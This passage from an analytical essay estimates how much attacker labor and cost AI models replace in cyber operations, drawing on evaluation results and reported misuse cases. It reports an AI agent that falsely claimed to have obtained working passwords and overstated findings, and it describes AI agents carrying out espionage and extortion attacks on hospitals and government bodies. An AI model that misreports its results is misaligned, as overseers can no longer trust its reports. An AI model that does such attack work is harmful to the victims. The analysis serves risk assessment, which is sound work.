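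The doubling times also agree, and they are close to the 4.2 months that the institute calculated from METR's software results. The studies tested many of the same models and Lyptus reused Peters's collections, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent studies. It still makes it unlikely that the growth is an artifact of one set of tasks.

### How the human times go wrong

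The time a human expert needs for a task is usually an estimate, a competition result or an average of a few attempts. Even professional evaluators rely largely on judgment. The AI Security Institute uses its experts' estimates for nearly two-thirds of its tasks and says they could be too high or too low.

The institute's company network, The Last Ones, shows how much such a figure can change. The institute had estimated that it would take a human expert 14 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts the time at roughly 20 hours. Both figures describe a 32-step attack. With the second figure, the 12 replaced hours in the earlier example become 18, even though the model is the same.

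Competition times come from real attempts, but by unusually fast people. For his hardest collection, Peters used "first blood" times, meaning the time until the first team submitted a correct answer. The fastest team in an international competition is far quicker than a typical professional, so these times are too short for ordinary experts. They are also clock times for a team, and the hours of labor can't be worked out from the submission time alone. If four people worked together on a problem for all 7.5 hours of its first-blood time, the labor was 30 hours, but if the team spent most of that time on other problems, the labor could be less than 7.5 hours.

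METR's practice of averaging only the successful attempts has a more predictable effect. The people who would have needed longest are the most likely to give up, so the average is too low. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

The choice of average matters even more when estimating labor. In an invented example, three experts finish a task in one, two and eight hours, and a fourth gives up after ten. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.5 hours, and the ordinary average is 3.7. But an employer would have paid for 21 hours of work to get three successes, or 7 hours per success. The geometric mean suits METR's purpose of ranking tasks by difficulty, but it is the wrong average for estimating labor. That estimate requires the individual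 times, including those of failed attempts.

Experts' times also depend on how well they know the target. Someone attempting a test task has usually never seen the system before and spends part of the time learning it. Peters cites psychological research showing that people complete short tasks faster the more often they have done them, and the same presumably holds for longer ones. A ransomware crew that has broken into fifty firms with the same backup software would need fewer hours for the next one than a newly hired tester would. A standard human baseline therefore overstates the labor a model saves such a crew, and probably understates the labor it saves a lone generalist who would have to learn the software first.

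Longer tasks matter most in a comparison with operations that take weeks or months, but they have the weakest baselines. Only six tasks in the institute's narrow suite take eight hours or more, and the institute has only a few human timings for them. It warns that other long tasks might be easier or harder for models.

### Why the trend is sturdier than the level

These errors affect doubling times much less than the horizons themselves. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would also double, but the ratio between an old model and a new one would stay the same. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But METR's testers differ in speed, and a consistent error as large as that difference would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If hackers vary as much as METR's engineers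 do, GPT-5.3 Codex's 3.1-hour horizon could be anywhere from 1.3 to 7.1 hours.

This is reasonably reassuring for commentators, since much of the public debate about time horizons concerns their trend, but it doesn't help an analyst who wants to compare a model with an attacker's workforce. That comparison depends on the length of the time horizon itself.

The trend could also be distorted if stronger people do the harder tasks. Long tasks would then look shorter than they would for an average expert, while short tasks would keep their proper lengths, so progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this in METR's data and has asked METR for the information needed. Peters's study almost certainly had this problem, since world-class teams set the times for his hardest tasks while he estimated the easy ones himself.

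### When models pass every task

A test can't show the upper limit of a model's ability if the model passes every task. The longest task in the AI Security Institute's narrow suite takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the cap, and solved the sixth every time once the institute removed it.

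Results like these are compatible with a very wide range of horizons. If a model's true success rate on 12-hour tasks is 95 percent and its slope is 0.7, the formula puts its 80 percent horizon at about 110 hours. With the same slope and a true rate of 99 percent, the horizon is more than 1,100 hours. The test can't reliably distinguish the two cases, because a model with a 95 percent rate would still have about a one-in-five chance of a perfect score over five attempts at each of the six long tasks. The first horizon is less than the labor in an operation at RAND's OC2 attacker level, and the second is about seven times that labor.

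Neither number is a reliable estimate. The institute also says its tasks are too short to determine how sharply these models' reliability would decline on longer ones. The result supports only a lower limit of 12 hours at 80 percent reliability, on tasks like these, with 2.5 million tokens.

METR has the same difficulty with software. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't find one. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

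Evaluators have two ways to get a measurable horizon back. One is to limit how many tokens the model can use. The institute keeps its cap at 2.5 million tokens partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. The cap also keeps results comparable from year to year. But the published horizon then describes a model working under a limit that no attacker has to accept. Even with the far higher cap on its ranges, the institute finds that more tokens would probably improve performance.

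The other way is to add longer tasks, as METR did in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the additions include tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish software tasks that take people about a working week. But timing four experts on a 40-hour task takes 160 hours of expert work for a single data point, and some of the experts will fail, so evaluators will probably rely on estimates for the longest tasks, where an error in hours is largest.

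METR's update also included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing a new test for AI models, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Hacking tests nearly always have an answer that a computer can check, whether a flag or a working exploit. Choosing a victim or deciding when to abandon an attack has no such answer, so a hacking horizon of any length is weak evidence of how well a model would make those decisions.

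### Skills that saturate at different speeds

A single horizon can also hide large differences between skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate on Irregular's short challenges was 100 percent in both network attack and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94 and 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51. The horizon would therefore have risen sharply between these models on a suite made up mostly of the first two kinds of task, but hardly at all on one made up only of evasion tasks.

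A perfect score can also depend on the age of the flaws in the test. In ExploitBench, models try to build exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which relays OpenAI's figures, the model scored 100 percent on it but only 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may simply be harder, or the model may have picked up information about the older ones in training. In that second case, the hours a human expert would need for the older flaws would be a poor measure of the work the model did, since an expert might need days to build such an exploit from scratch but only an hour to adapt a published one.

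CAISI avoids the problem of human times by scoring models only on their results across several benchmarks. Each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. The score is enough to rank models, and evaluators can add new benchmarks without timing anyone. But converting it into labor would require a slope for how steeply the odds of success fall as tasks get longer, and the result is very sensitive to that slope. A 400-point gain corresponds to a horizon ten times as long if the slope for hacking tasks is 1, and about 27 times as long if it is 0.7.

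### Reading the newest range results

Cyber ranges have stayed difficult for models longer than short tasks have, but not by much. In the spring, Mythos Preview completed the institute's range The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute doesn't calculate time horizons from its ranges because it had only those two, too few to fit a curve.

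Zero Energy, the harder network that followed, took five months to design, build and secure. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he and his colleagues had expected it to hold out for a lot longer. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in a median of 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra in a median of 42.6. These are the models' own running times, which METR's method ignores. Treating them as expert-hours would be a mistake, because the slower model would appear to have done almost three times as much work.

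Twelve successes in twelve runs also leave some doubt about reliability. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty. So even with a good human baseline for Zero Energy, the result would show only that GPT-6.2 Astra can probably complete this one network about four times in five or better. If experts needed 60 hours to complete it, an analyst could credit the model with 60 hours of work on that network, before subtracting supervision. The analyst couldn't assume that the model would succeed at other 60-hour attacks.

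## Counting the hours a model replaces

A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can manage, not the amount of work an attacker has for it. A 50 percent horizon of 10 hours means that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take an expert 10 hours. The most common mistake in converting a test result into labor is to read the horizon as the time the model saves an attacker.

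Three attackers using that model could save quite different amounts of time. Under the horizon formula with the borrowed slope of 0.7, the model succeeds at a one-hour task 83 percent of the time, so an attacker with one such task saves about 50 minutes on average. An attacker with forty half-hour tasks saves about 18 hours, because the model completes 89 percent of them. An attacker who needs a single 40-hour exploit has a 27 percent chance of getting it, for an average saving of 11 hours. All three also have to spend some time supervising the model.

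### The ledger

To count the hours, an analyst has to start from the attacker's work and go through it one kind of task at a time:

Replaced labor = sum of (hours × success rate) − supervision time

The hours are the total time an expert would need for that kind of task in the operation. The success rate comes from test tasks of a similar kind and length.

The Last Ones, a cyber range, is a simple first example because it can count as a single task. An expert would need about 20 hours for its 32 steps, and Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts in the AI Security Institute's spring tests. If partial runs count for nothing, the model does about 12 expert-hours of work per run on average (20 × 0.6).

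The 12 hours is an average over runs that each yield either 20 hours or nothing. Ten runs are a small sample, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 26 to 88 percent, which would put the average anywhere from 5 to 18 hours. The success rate also depends on how much computing the model may use. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's paper on its ranges, found that each doubling of the computing budget improved performance by a similar amount, with no sign of leveling off.

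The six successes on this network replace at most 20 hours of labor, not 120, because an attacker needs to break into a given network only once.

Partial runs are harder to convert into hours because, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out, the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. By July, according to UK AISI and CAISI, the leading American models were averaging 28.5 of the 32 steps, which is 89 percent of the steps but a smaller share of the 20 hours. If a model finished six runs of ten and still averaged 28.5 steps, its other four runs stopped around step 23. UK AISI had earlier found that the first 22 steps make up 43 percent of the work, so step 23 is about the halfway point, or 10 hours. Counting partial runs would then raise the model's average from 12 hours per run to 16.

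Those extra hours are useful only if a person or another model can take over. A crew with an expert can continue from step 23. Another model may also be able to, since Sperisen and colleagues saw one model continue from where a different one had stopped, which saved time and money. The second model should then get credit only for the steps it did itself. A lone novice may be stuck. The institute notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that step counts don't show why a model stalls. The novice needs an expert if the model lacks the skill for the next step, but starting again might be enough if it lost track of a long plan.

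A real operation involves several kinds of task, so the estimate needs to list the hours for each kind separately. The invented figures below are for an attack that would take experts 80 hours.

| Kind of work | Expert-hours | Success rate | Expected hours done | Supervision (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and studying the victim | 12 | 90% | 10.8 | 1 |
| Getting into the network | 16 | 50% | 8.0 | 3 |
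| Moving through it and taking data | 20 | 60% | 12.0 | 4 |
| Sorting the stolen data | 12 | 90% | 10.8 | 1 |
| Negotiating with the victim | 20 | Not tested | – | – |
| Total | 80 | | 41.6 | 9 |

The replaced labor is 41.6 − 9, or about 33 hours.

Adding up the lines this way is correct only if someone can complete the tasks the model fails. Half the time, the model doesn't get into the network, and an expert has to spend 16 hours doing it by hand before the later lines count. An attacker with no expert needs the model to succeed at all four tested tasks in a row. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 24 percent, and the labor the model is expected to replace falls from 42 hours to 15, before subtracting supervision. The model therefore replaces almost three times as much labor for an experienced crew as for a beginner, although the beginner may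 care more about the 24 percent chance of success than about the hours.

### How much of the operation the tests cover

For the newest models, the success rate is becoming the least informative part of the estimate. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network in every completed run, so their success rate on similar work is presumably close to 100 percent. The total hours replaced then dep
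end mostly on coverage, the share of an operation's labor made up of tasks like those in the test.

In the invented ledger, the tests cover 60 of 80 hours, or 75 percent. Counting none of the 20 untested hours as replaced gives a cautious figure of 33 replaced hours. An analyst can report this alongside a figure of 43, which assumes that the model negotiates as well as it does everything else and needs as much supervision.

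The most fully developed method for estimating coverage is in a 2025 framework by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They analyzed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks, along with other incident records, and picked seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and the use of previously unknown flaws. They split each type into the seven phases of a standard model from the defense company Lockheed Martin.

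Next, the researchers used breach reports from the security firm Mandiant and the survey of Google experts about repeating 13 famous attacks to look for bottlenecks. They defined a bottleneck as a phase that took at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources.

| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks where it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19% |
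| Weaponization | Builds the attack tools | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to break in | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control | Communicates with the machines it has taken over | 3 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | Does what it broke in to do | 5 | 18% |

Finally, Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 challenges that each test at least one skill needed at a bottleneck. The challenges came from a private library owned by the company Pattern Labs, so models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. In some, the model must find and exploit a flaw in a single machine. In others, it must avoid detection or reach a goal in a simulated network. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is long obsolete, so its scores no longer matter.

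The shares in the table are still useful because they limit how much of an attack's labor a test score can represent. A perfect score on a test with only exploitation tasks accounts for about 10 of every 100 hours in the average attack. A range that starts inside the network can account for more, but even with full credit for exploitation and everything after it, the total is only 37 percent of the work, because building tools and studying the target take so much time.

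These percentages give all 13 attacks equal weight, regardless of size. If the study's dollar averages also cover all 13, the final phase makes up 63 percent of the combined cost rather than 18 percent, almost entirely because of SolarWinds. A test of that phase would cover most of the labor in an operation like SolarWinds but very little in most of the others. The analyst has to choose shares that fit the attack being studied, and none of the 13 is much like a routine ransomware attack on a mid-sized firm.

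The challenges are also hard to convert into hours for each phase of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues graded them from "strawman" to "hard" but published no expert-hours for them. A model that passes a few reconnaissance challenges hasn't shown that it can do all the reconnaissance in an attack, so crediting it with the whole phase would give it too much credit. Their framework is meant to score how far AI lowers the cost of each phase, but they published only success rates and a shaded chart of where costs might fall.

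Bottlenecks affect the speed of an attack as well as the labor it takes. The think tank IAPS notes in *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* that human operators spend hours or days on the stages of an attack, and that some stages slow the whole campaign. A model that does only the quick stages leaves most of the hours of work to humans.

Evidence on what attackers use AI for can help an analyst choose which work to test. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studied people who used AI for cyber operations and rated 33 percent of them medium or high risk in the first half of the period, and 56 percent in the second. The growth came mainly from work inside victims' networks, such as stealing passwords and moving between machines. Most of the other users were building malicious programs and disguising them. A test suite of malware-writing tasks would therefore miss much of the labor that the more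 dangerous users now hand over to AI.

### Hours of different grades

An hour of a beginner's work and an hour of a veteran's work are not interchangeable, so the ledger should keep them apart. The AI Security Institute sorts its short tasks by the experience they call for. AISI gives this breakdown of the 70 tasks it uses to compare models over time:

| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
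| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

A model that solved every task except the eight hardest would score 89 percent. That score would be very misleading to a gang hoping to replace its one experienced hacker, because the eight tasks the model failed are the ones most likely to need that person's skill.

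No number of novice hours can reliably replace an expert hour, because a task that needs ten years' experience usually can't be broken into simple tasks. Giving the participants in RAND's trial another eight hours each, or having ten of them work together, might have helped a little with the harder attack sequences.

Suppose an operation needs 50 apprentice hours, 40 practitioner hours and 10 expert hours. One model does all the apprentice work, which replaces 50 hours, but the attacker still has to find an expert. Another does only the expert work. It replaces just 10 hours, but it lets groups that have practitioners and no expert carry out the operation. Ranking the models by total hours replaced would put the first far above the second, even though the second is more useful to an attacker who can't recruit an expert.

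Counting hours separately for each grade of work also shows progress that a total can hide. No model could complete the AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, the institute reported that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of them. The count for expert hours would have gone from zero to most of the work in that year, while the counts for easier work had much less room to rise.

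The levels describe how much experience a task requires, not how long it takes. An expert-level task may take an hour while an apprentice-level task takes a week, so each line of the ledger needs to include both the level and the time.

### What supervision costs

Supervision time is the hardest to estimate, because most tests don't involve supervision. On a cyber range, the model works alone and a program checks whether it has reached the goal. An attacker has no such program, so if the model reports that a stolen password works, someone has to check, which takes time whether or not the report is true.

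A model might report 60 finds in a day, of which 20 are real. At ten minutes each, checking all 60 takes 10 hours. If an expert would have needed 15 hours to make the 20 real finds, the model has replaced only 5 hours of expert work. A model that reported only the 20 real finds would need about 3 hours of checking and replace nearly 12.

An attacker can lose time by using a model for a short task. SC Media describes a comparison, made with older models, in which an AI agent worked for an hour, used its tools about 500 times and failed to find how an intruder had got into a system. A human analyst found the way in within about five minutes. The agent could have saved at most those five minutes, so anyone who spent longer than that watching it lost time. The researchers concluded that agents do well at low cost when someone gives them enough direction and a clear target. The human work of providing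 these should be counted too.

The best-known evidence on human supervision of AI in real attacks comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 the company detected a group, which it believes the Chinese state sponsored, using its coding agent Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Human operators picked the targets and approved the main decisions, such as moving from studying a target to attacking it. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

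If that were a share of hours, people doing the remaining 10 to 20 percent of the work could accomplish five to ten times as much as before, so one or two people could do the work of a ten-person team.

Anthropic inferred the model's share of the work from the pace of activity, the volume of requests and the pattern of use. Any share based on the number of actions would exaggerate how many expert hours the model replaced in fast, repetitive work. A model that tries hundreds of passwords in a few minutes performs hundreds of actions, but an expert with an ordinary tool might spend only minutes on the same job.

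The percentage also covers only tactical work, which excludes choosing the targets and building the software that split each attack into small jobs for Claude. Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude, and it found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer operations. Suppose tactical work made up 60 percent of the campaign's hours (an invented figure). Even if the model did 85 percent of those hours, it did only 51 percent of the total. The same number of people could then accomplish about twice as much as before, rather than the roughly seven times as much they could if the model did 85 percent of all the hours.

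Anthropic also gives example timings for two parts of the campaign:

| Work | Claude's running time | Human operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and using it to get in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Copying a database and sorting its contents | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

The operator spent 3 to 6 percent as long as the model did, if the shortest times are compared with each other and the longest with each other. That is well below the 10 to 20 percent of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people. The extra effort may have gone into setting up the campaign and checking results, because ten minutes is hardly enough to verify the claims from several hours of the model's work.

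Claude made many claims that needed checking. It reported obtaining passwords that turned out not to work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The security company Irregular, which analyzed the case in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, says that people had to step back in to check whether the access was real, and that this slowed the campaign. No one has published how many hours the checking took.

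Claude's running time shouldn't count as replaced labor. The model worked for up to four hours in the first line of the table, but an expert might have needed one hour or forty. The operator's minutes are more useful, since they are human time and give a rough minimum for supervision.

The hours spent building the attack software count too. If it took 600 hours (again an invented figure), that comes to 20 hours per target for a group with 30 targets, but a group with one target would spend all 600 on it. Automation on this scale starts saving labor much sooner for attackers with many victims.

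### People who work with a model's help

When a person does the work and uses a model as an assistant, multiplying task hours by the model's success rate gives the wrong answer. The saving is the difference between the time the person takes alone and the time they take with help:

Hours saved = hours alone × (1 − 1 / speed ratio)

RAND's trial is the obvious source for the ratio. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. At those rates, AI would save a novice 5.5 hours on a job that takes ten hours without it, and a technical participant 2.9 hours. Neither result was statistically significant, so the true saving could well be zero.

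Leaving out the people who failed makes the ratios hard to interpret. For example, ten people might finish a challenge alone in four hours each. With AI, the same ten might finish in two hours, and ten weaker people who would otherwise have failed might finish in six. The average time would be four hours both with and without AI, so the ratio would show no gain, even though the AI helped all twenty. This bias may have lowered the novices' ratio in particular, because AI access raised their completion rate on the easiest challenge the most.

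The eight-hour limit could have a similar effect. Someone who would have needed twelve hours without AI counts as a failure rather than a slow finisher, which makes the group without AI look faster than it was.

Applying the ratio to a whole operation would also be a mistake, because novices gained most on the first questions of each attack sequence. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave people some basic skills or the motivation to keep going. Someone who has already carried out several attacks doesn't need that help again.

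Refusals added to the time participants spent. Half of the participants with AI had a model decline to answer at least once, and 40 percent of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker using a model without safeguards would avoid that delay, so the trial may understate how much time such an attacker would save.

The speed ratio is undefined when the person would never finish alone, because the formula needs the hours they would take unaided. This was the case for nearly everyone on the harder challenges. The problem matters in practice because agents in the follow-up by Sperisen and colleagues solved the challenges that had defeated those participants. The agents worked from simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge, and people stepped in only occasionally, when a program stopped responding.

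That work should be counted in the main ledger as the hours a competent professional would need. The trial can't provide those hours because so few people finished. An evaluator would have to pay professionals to do the challenges and record how long they take.

The follow-up also raises a question about the last term of the ledger. If a beginner can supervise the agent, subtracting the beginner's hours from expert hours mixes two kinds of labor. If an attacker uses two novice hours to get ten expert hours of work, the difference of eight measures neither expert nor novice time. It is clearer to report the ten expert hours and two novice hours separately.

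### Estimating a team from the extortion case

A real criminal case is a harder test for the ledger. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand payment to keep it private, "potentially affecting at least 17 distinct organizations" in a month. The victims included hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude scanned for vulnerable systems, helped break into networks, disguised malicious programs and sorted the stolen data. It also studied victims' finances to suggest ransoms and wrote notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000.

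Anthropic concluded that one operator could now have the impact of an entire criminal team. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence work, was a little more careful. In an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, he said such an operation would otherwise have required "maybe a team of sophisticated actors". Neither statement gives the size of the team.

An analyst can attempt an estimate using SaferAI's figure of ten person-days, or 80 hours, per completed ransomware attack. Seventeen attacks would take 1,360 hours, a month's work for 8.5 people at 160 hours each. Subtracting the criminal, who was presumably working full time, leaves 7.5 people, or 1,200 hours of replaced labor. The 8.5-person total is close to the ten people in RAND's OC3, but much of that is luck, because other figures from the earlier section on attackers' workloads give very different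 team sizes.

| Labor assumed per victim | Hours for 17 victims | People needed for a month |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, roughly the average time ransomware attackers spent inside a network in 2023 | 408 | 2.6 |
| 80 hours, for a completed attack | 1,360 | 8.5 |
| 340 hours, for a successful break-in with failed attempts included | 5,780 | 36 |

The number of victims is uncertain. "Potentially affecting" doesn't mean that the criminal fully breached all 17 networks, and some of the attacks may have ended early. Work on them may also have started before the month in question.

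These victims probably took less labor than SaferAI's. The criminal didn't encrypt anyone's systems, which removes part of the work in a ransomware attack. The criminal also found victims by scanning the internet for exposed devices and going after whatever turned up. Breaking into the 17 weakest of several thousand systems is much easier than breaking into 17 that someone picked in advance. But the 80-hour figure leaves out failed attempts, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many there were. A team of three to nine people seems most plausible, though this range is a judgment.

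The estimate also assumes that the criminal spent the whole month supervising the model. That seems fair, since Anthropic later wrote that people had remained closely involved in directing this operation, unlike in the espionage campaign it detected that September. If the criminal spent only half the month supervising, the replaced labor rises by 80 hours, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the victims.

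The criminal's own skill matters more, and accounts of it differ. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes someone "with limited technical skills", which would mean Claude supplied expertise the criminal lacked. Klein's remark was about what a sophisticated actor could now do alone. Anthropic's report fits Klein's version better, because the criminal had given Claude a file of preferred methods for tasks ranging from finding user accounts to avoiding detection. A beginner would have had trouble writing that file. If the criminal was experienced, the case shows one expert doing the work of several and is weak evidence that a novice could have done the same with the model.

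## Putting a dollar figure on the work

An analyst can price the expert hours an AI replaces at the expert's rate or at the cost of the AI's computing, and the two figures can be very different. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) cites a reverse-engineering challenge from the AI Security Institute that took an expert about 12 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved it in just over ten minutes, for $1.73 in computing. At $100 an hour, the expert's work would have cost about $1,200.

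The $1,200 is the replacement cost. An attacker without the model would have needed that much money or the equivalent in skilled labor, so this figure shows what size of attacker the work resembles. The $1.73 is the running cost, which shows who can now afford the work. If a model did $800,000 worth of expert work for $800, the work would resemble an OC3 operation, but a lone amateur with an OC1 budget could pay for it. Reporting only the $800 would make the work look trivial, while reporting only the $800,000 would make it look far beyond an amateur's reach.

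Public statements often give either the labor replaced or the cost of running the models, but not both. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* cites a claim by the security company Palo Alto Networks that leading models did "a full year's worth" of penetration testing in under three weeks. In penetration testing, professionals try to break into a system with its owner's permission. The claim describes the labor replaced but not what the models cost to run. It is also unclear whether the year of work is one tester's or a whole department's, so the replacement cost could be anywhere from about $125,000 to several million dollars.

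### Which hourly rate to use

The replacement cost depends heavily on whose pay the analyst uses. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulated company network, and those hours can be worth from $290 to $4,800.

| Basis | Rate per hour | 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Salary of a Russian cyber expert ($30,000 a year) | $14 | $290 |
| Average salary of a US penetration tester ($125,034 a year) | $60 | $1,200 |
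| Flat fee for a short engagement ($2,000 for ten hours) | $200 | $4,000 |
| Cost of Google's security staff ($500,000 a year) | $240 | $4,800 |

The annual figures assume 2,080 paid hours, or 40 hours a week for 52 weeks. The tester's salary and the flat fee come from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). Lin, Jones and colleagues asked their testers to work at least ten hours, so the fee came to at most $200 per hour.

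A salary understates what an employer pays. The loaded cost adds payroll taxes, benefits, equipment and management, and divides the total by the hours an employee spends testing. If overheads added 30 percent and the tester spent 1,600 hours a year on tests (both invented figures), the $60 hourly salary would become a loaded cost of about $102 an hour. A consultancy has to charge more than that because its fees also cover unbilled time, finding clients and profit.

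The right hourly rate depends on how the attacker would otherwise have gotten the work done. The hours should be priced at local pay if a crime group would have taken on another permanent member, and at something closer to a contract rate if it would have hired a specialist for a week. Any rate works for comparing two models, as long as it is the same for both.

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) propose a sensible order for finding a rate: first what a test's creators paid their own experts, then closely related studies, and market rates only when neither is available. Hacking evaluators who pay professionals to attempt their tasks could publish those payments along with the times.

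### The cost of one success

The price of a single attempt is the running cost of a result only if the model always succeeds. Otherwise, the failures have to be paid for too:

Expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate + checking

Dividing by the success rate works because a model that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* independent attempts on average to succeed once. Erol and colleagues call the result, excluding the cost of checking, the "cost-of-pass". It is infinite when the success rate is zero, since no amount of spending will get a success from a model that can't do the task.

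Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* applies the same idea to hacking. On a challenge involving a misused encryption scheme, a leading model from late 2025 succeeded in 1.7 percent of runs at $3.81 a run, so a success cost $224 on average. On another, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16 percent of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Those runs cost more partly because Irregular allowed up to 1,000 steps in each, compared with 100 on the encryption challenge.

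The successful runs cost only $2.87 and $7.15, since a run stops when the model reaches the goal, whereas a failed run may continue to the limit. Quoting only these prices would understate the cost of a success by a factor of 78 in one case and 135 in the other.

The cost per success rises very quickly as the success rate falls, and checking each attempt can make it rise faster. The next table assumes that an attempt costs $10 and that a person paid $60 an hour spends 15 minutes checking it.

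| Success rate | Attempts needed on average | Model cost | Model cost plus checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $20 | $50 |
| 10% | 10 | $100 | $250 |
| 1% | 100 | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 |

At $25 per attempt, using this model is cheaper than hiring an expert for $1,200 as long as it succeeds more than about 2 percent of the time ($25 ÷ $1,200). An attacker who can't find an expert at any price might still pay for the model at lower success rates.

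These are averages, and an unlucky attacker pays much more. An attacker who makes 100 attempts at a 1 percent success rate still has a 37 percent chance of failing every time. Reaching a 95 percent chance of at least one success takes about three times the average number of attempts, so an attacker who wants that level of certainty must budget about three times the expected cost.

The success rate is also hard to measure when successes are rare. Irregular doesn't give its number of runs, but 4.16 percent would fit one success in 24. If that was the result, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 21 percent and the cost per success from $190 to $38,000, so the $965 figure would be little more than a guess at the order of magnitude.

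The cost of finding an unknown flaw depends on which runs are counted. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The run that found it cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost under $20,000. They note that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would find the flaw.

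The thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings. Someone who could use all of them would have paid a few hundred dollars for each, while someone who wanted only the most serious flaw would have paid nearly $20,000 for it. The same search can therefore have a different cost per success for a defender, who wants to fix every flaw in a program, than for an attacker, who may need just one that works.

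### What checking adds

Checking a reported flaw is almost free when a program can do it. Carlini and colleagues mostly looked for errors in how programs handle memory, and a standard tool reliably detects whether these errors have occurred. But they also wanted to know how serious each flaw was, so Anthropic hired professional security contractors to review every report before sending it to the software's maintainers.

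The AI Security Institute had a similar experience when it tested its own research platform. One model found a multi-step attack for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. Source code analysis needed the most human time, since only the most experienced engineers could separate the important reports from the noise. The institute had expected it to need little because it was easy to set up.

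Even a little human attention can cost as much as running the model. Crosley reports an Anthropic test in which the open model GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from the public details of a fix to the Chrome browser. The work took eight hours of model time, which cost $20.40, and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention, which would cost $20 at $60 an hour.

### When cheap retries make a weak model useful

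A weak model can cost less per success than a strong one if its attempts are cheap enough. For example, a strong model that succeeds half the time at $50 an attempt costs $100 per success, while a weak model that succeeds 1 percent of the time at 50 cents an attempt costs $50. But if a person has to spend $15 checking each attempt, the strong model costs $130 per success and the weak one costs $1,550. Cheap retries therefore help most when the attacker can tell automatically whether an attempt has worked.

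Cost per success is also useful only when failure doesn't harm the attacker. Irregular's examples are attackers who can try many targets or retry the same one without consequences. A low cost per success doesn't help an intruder who must avoid setting off an alarm.

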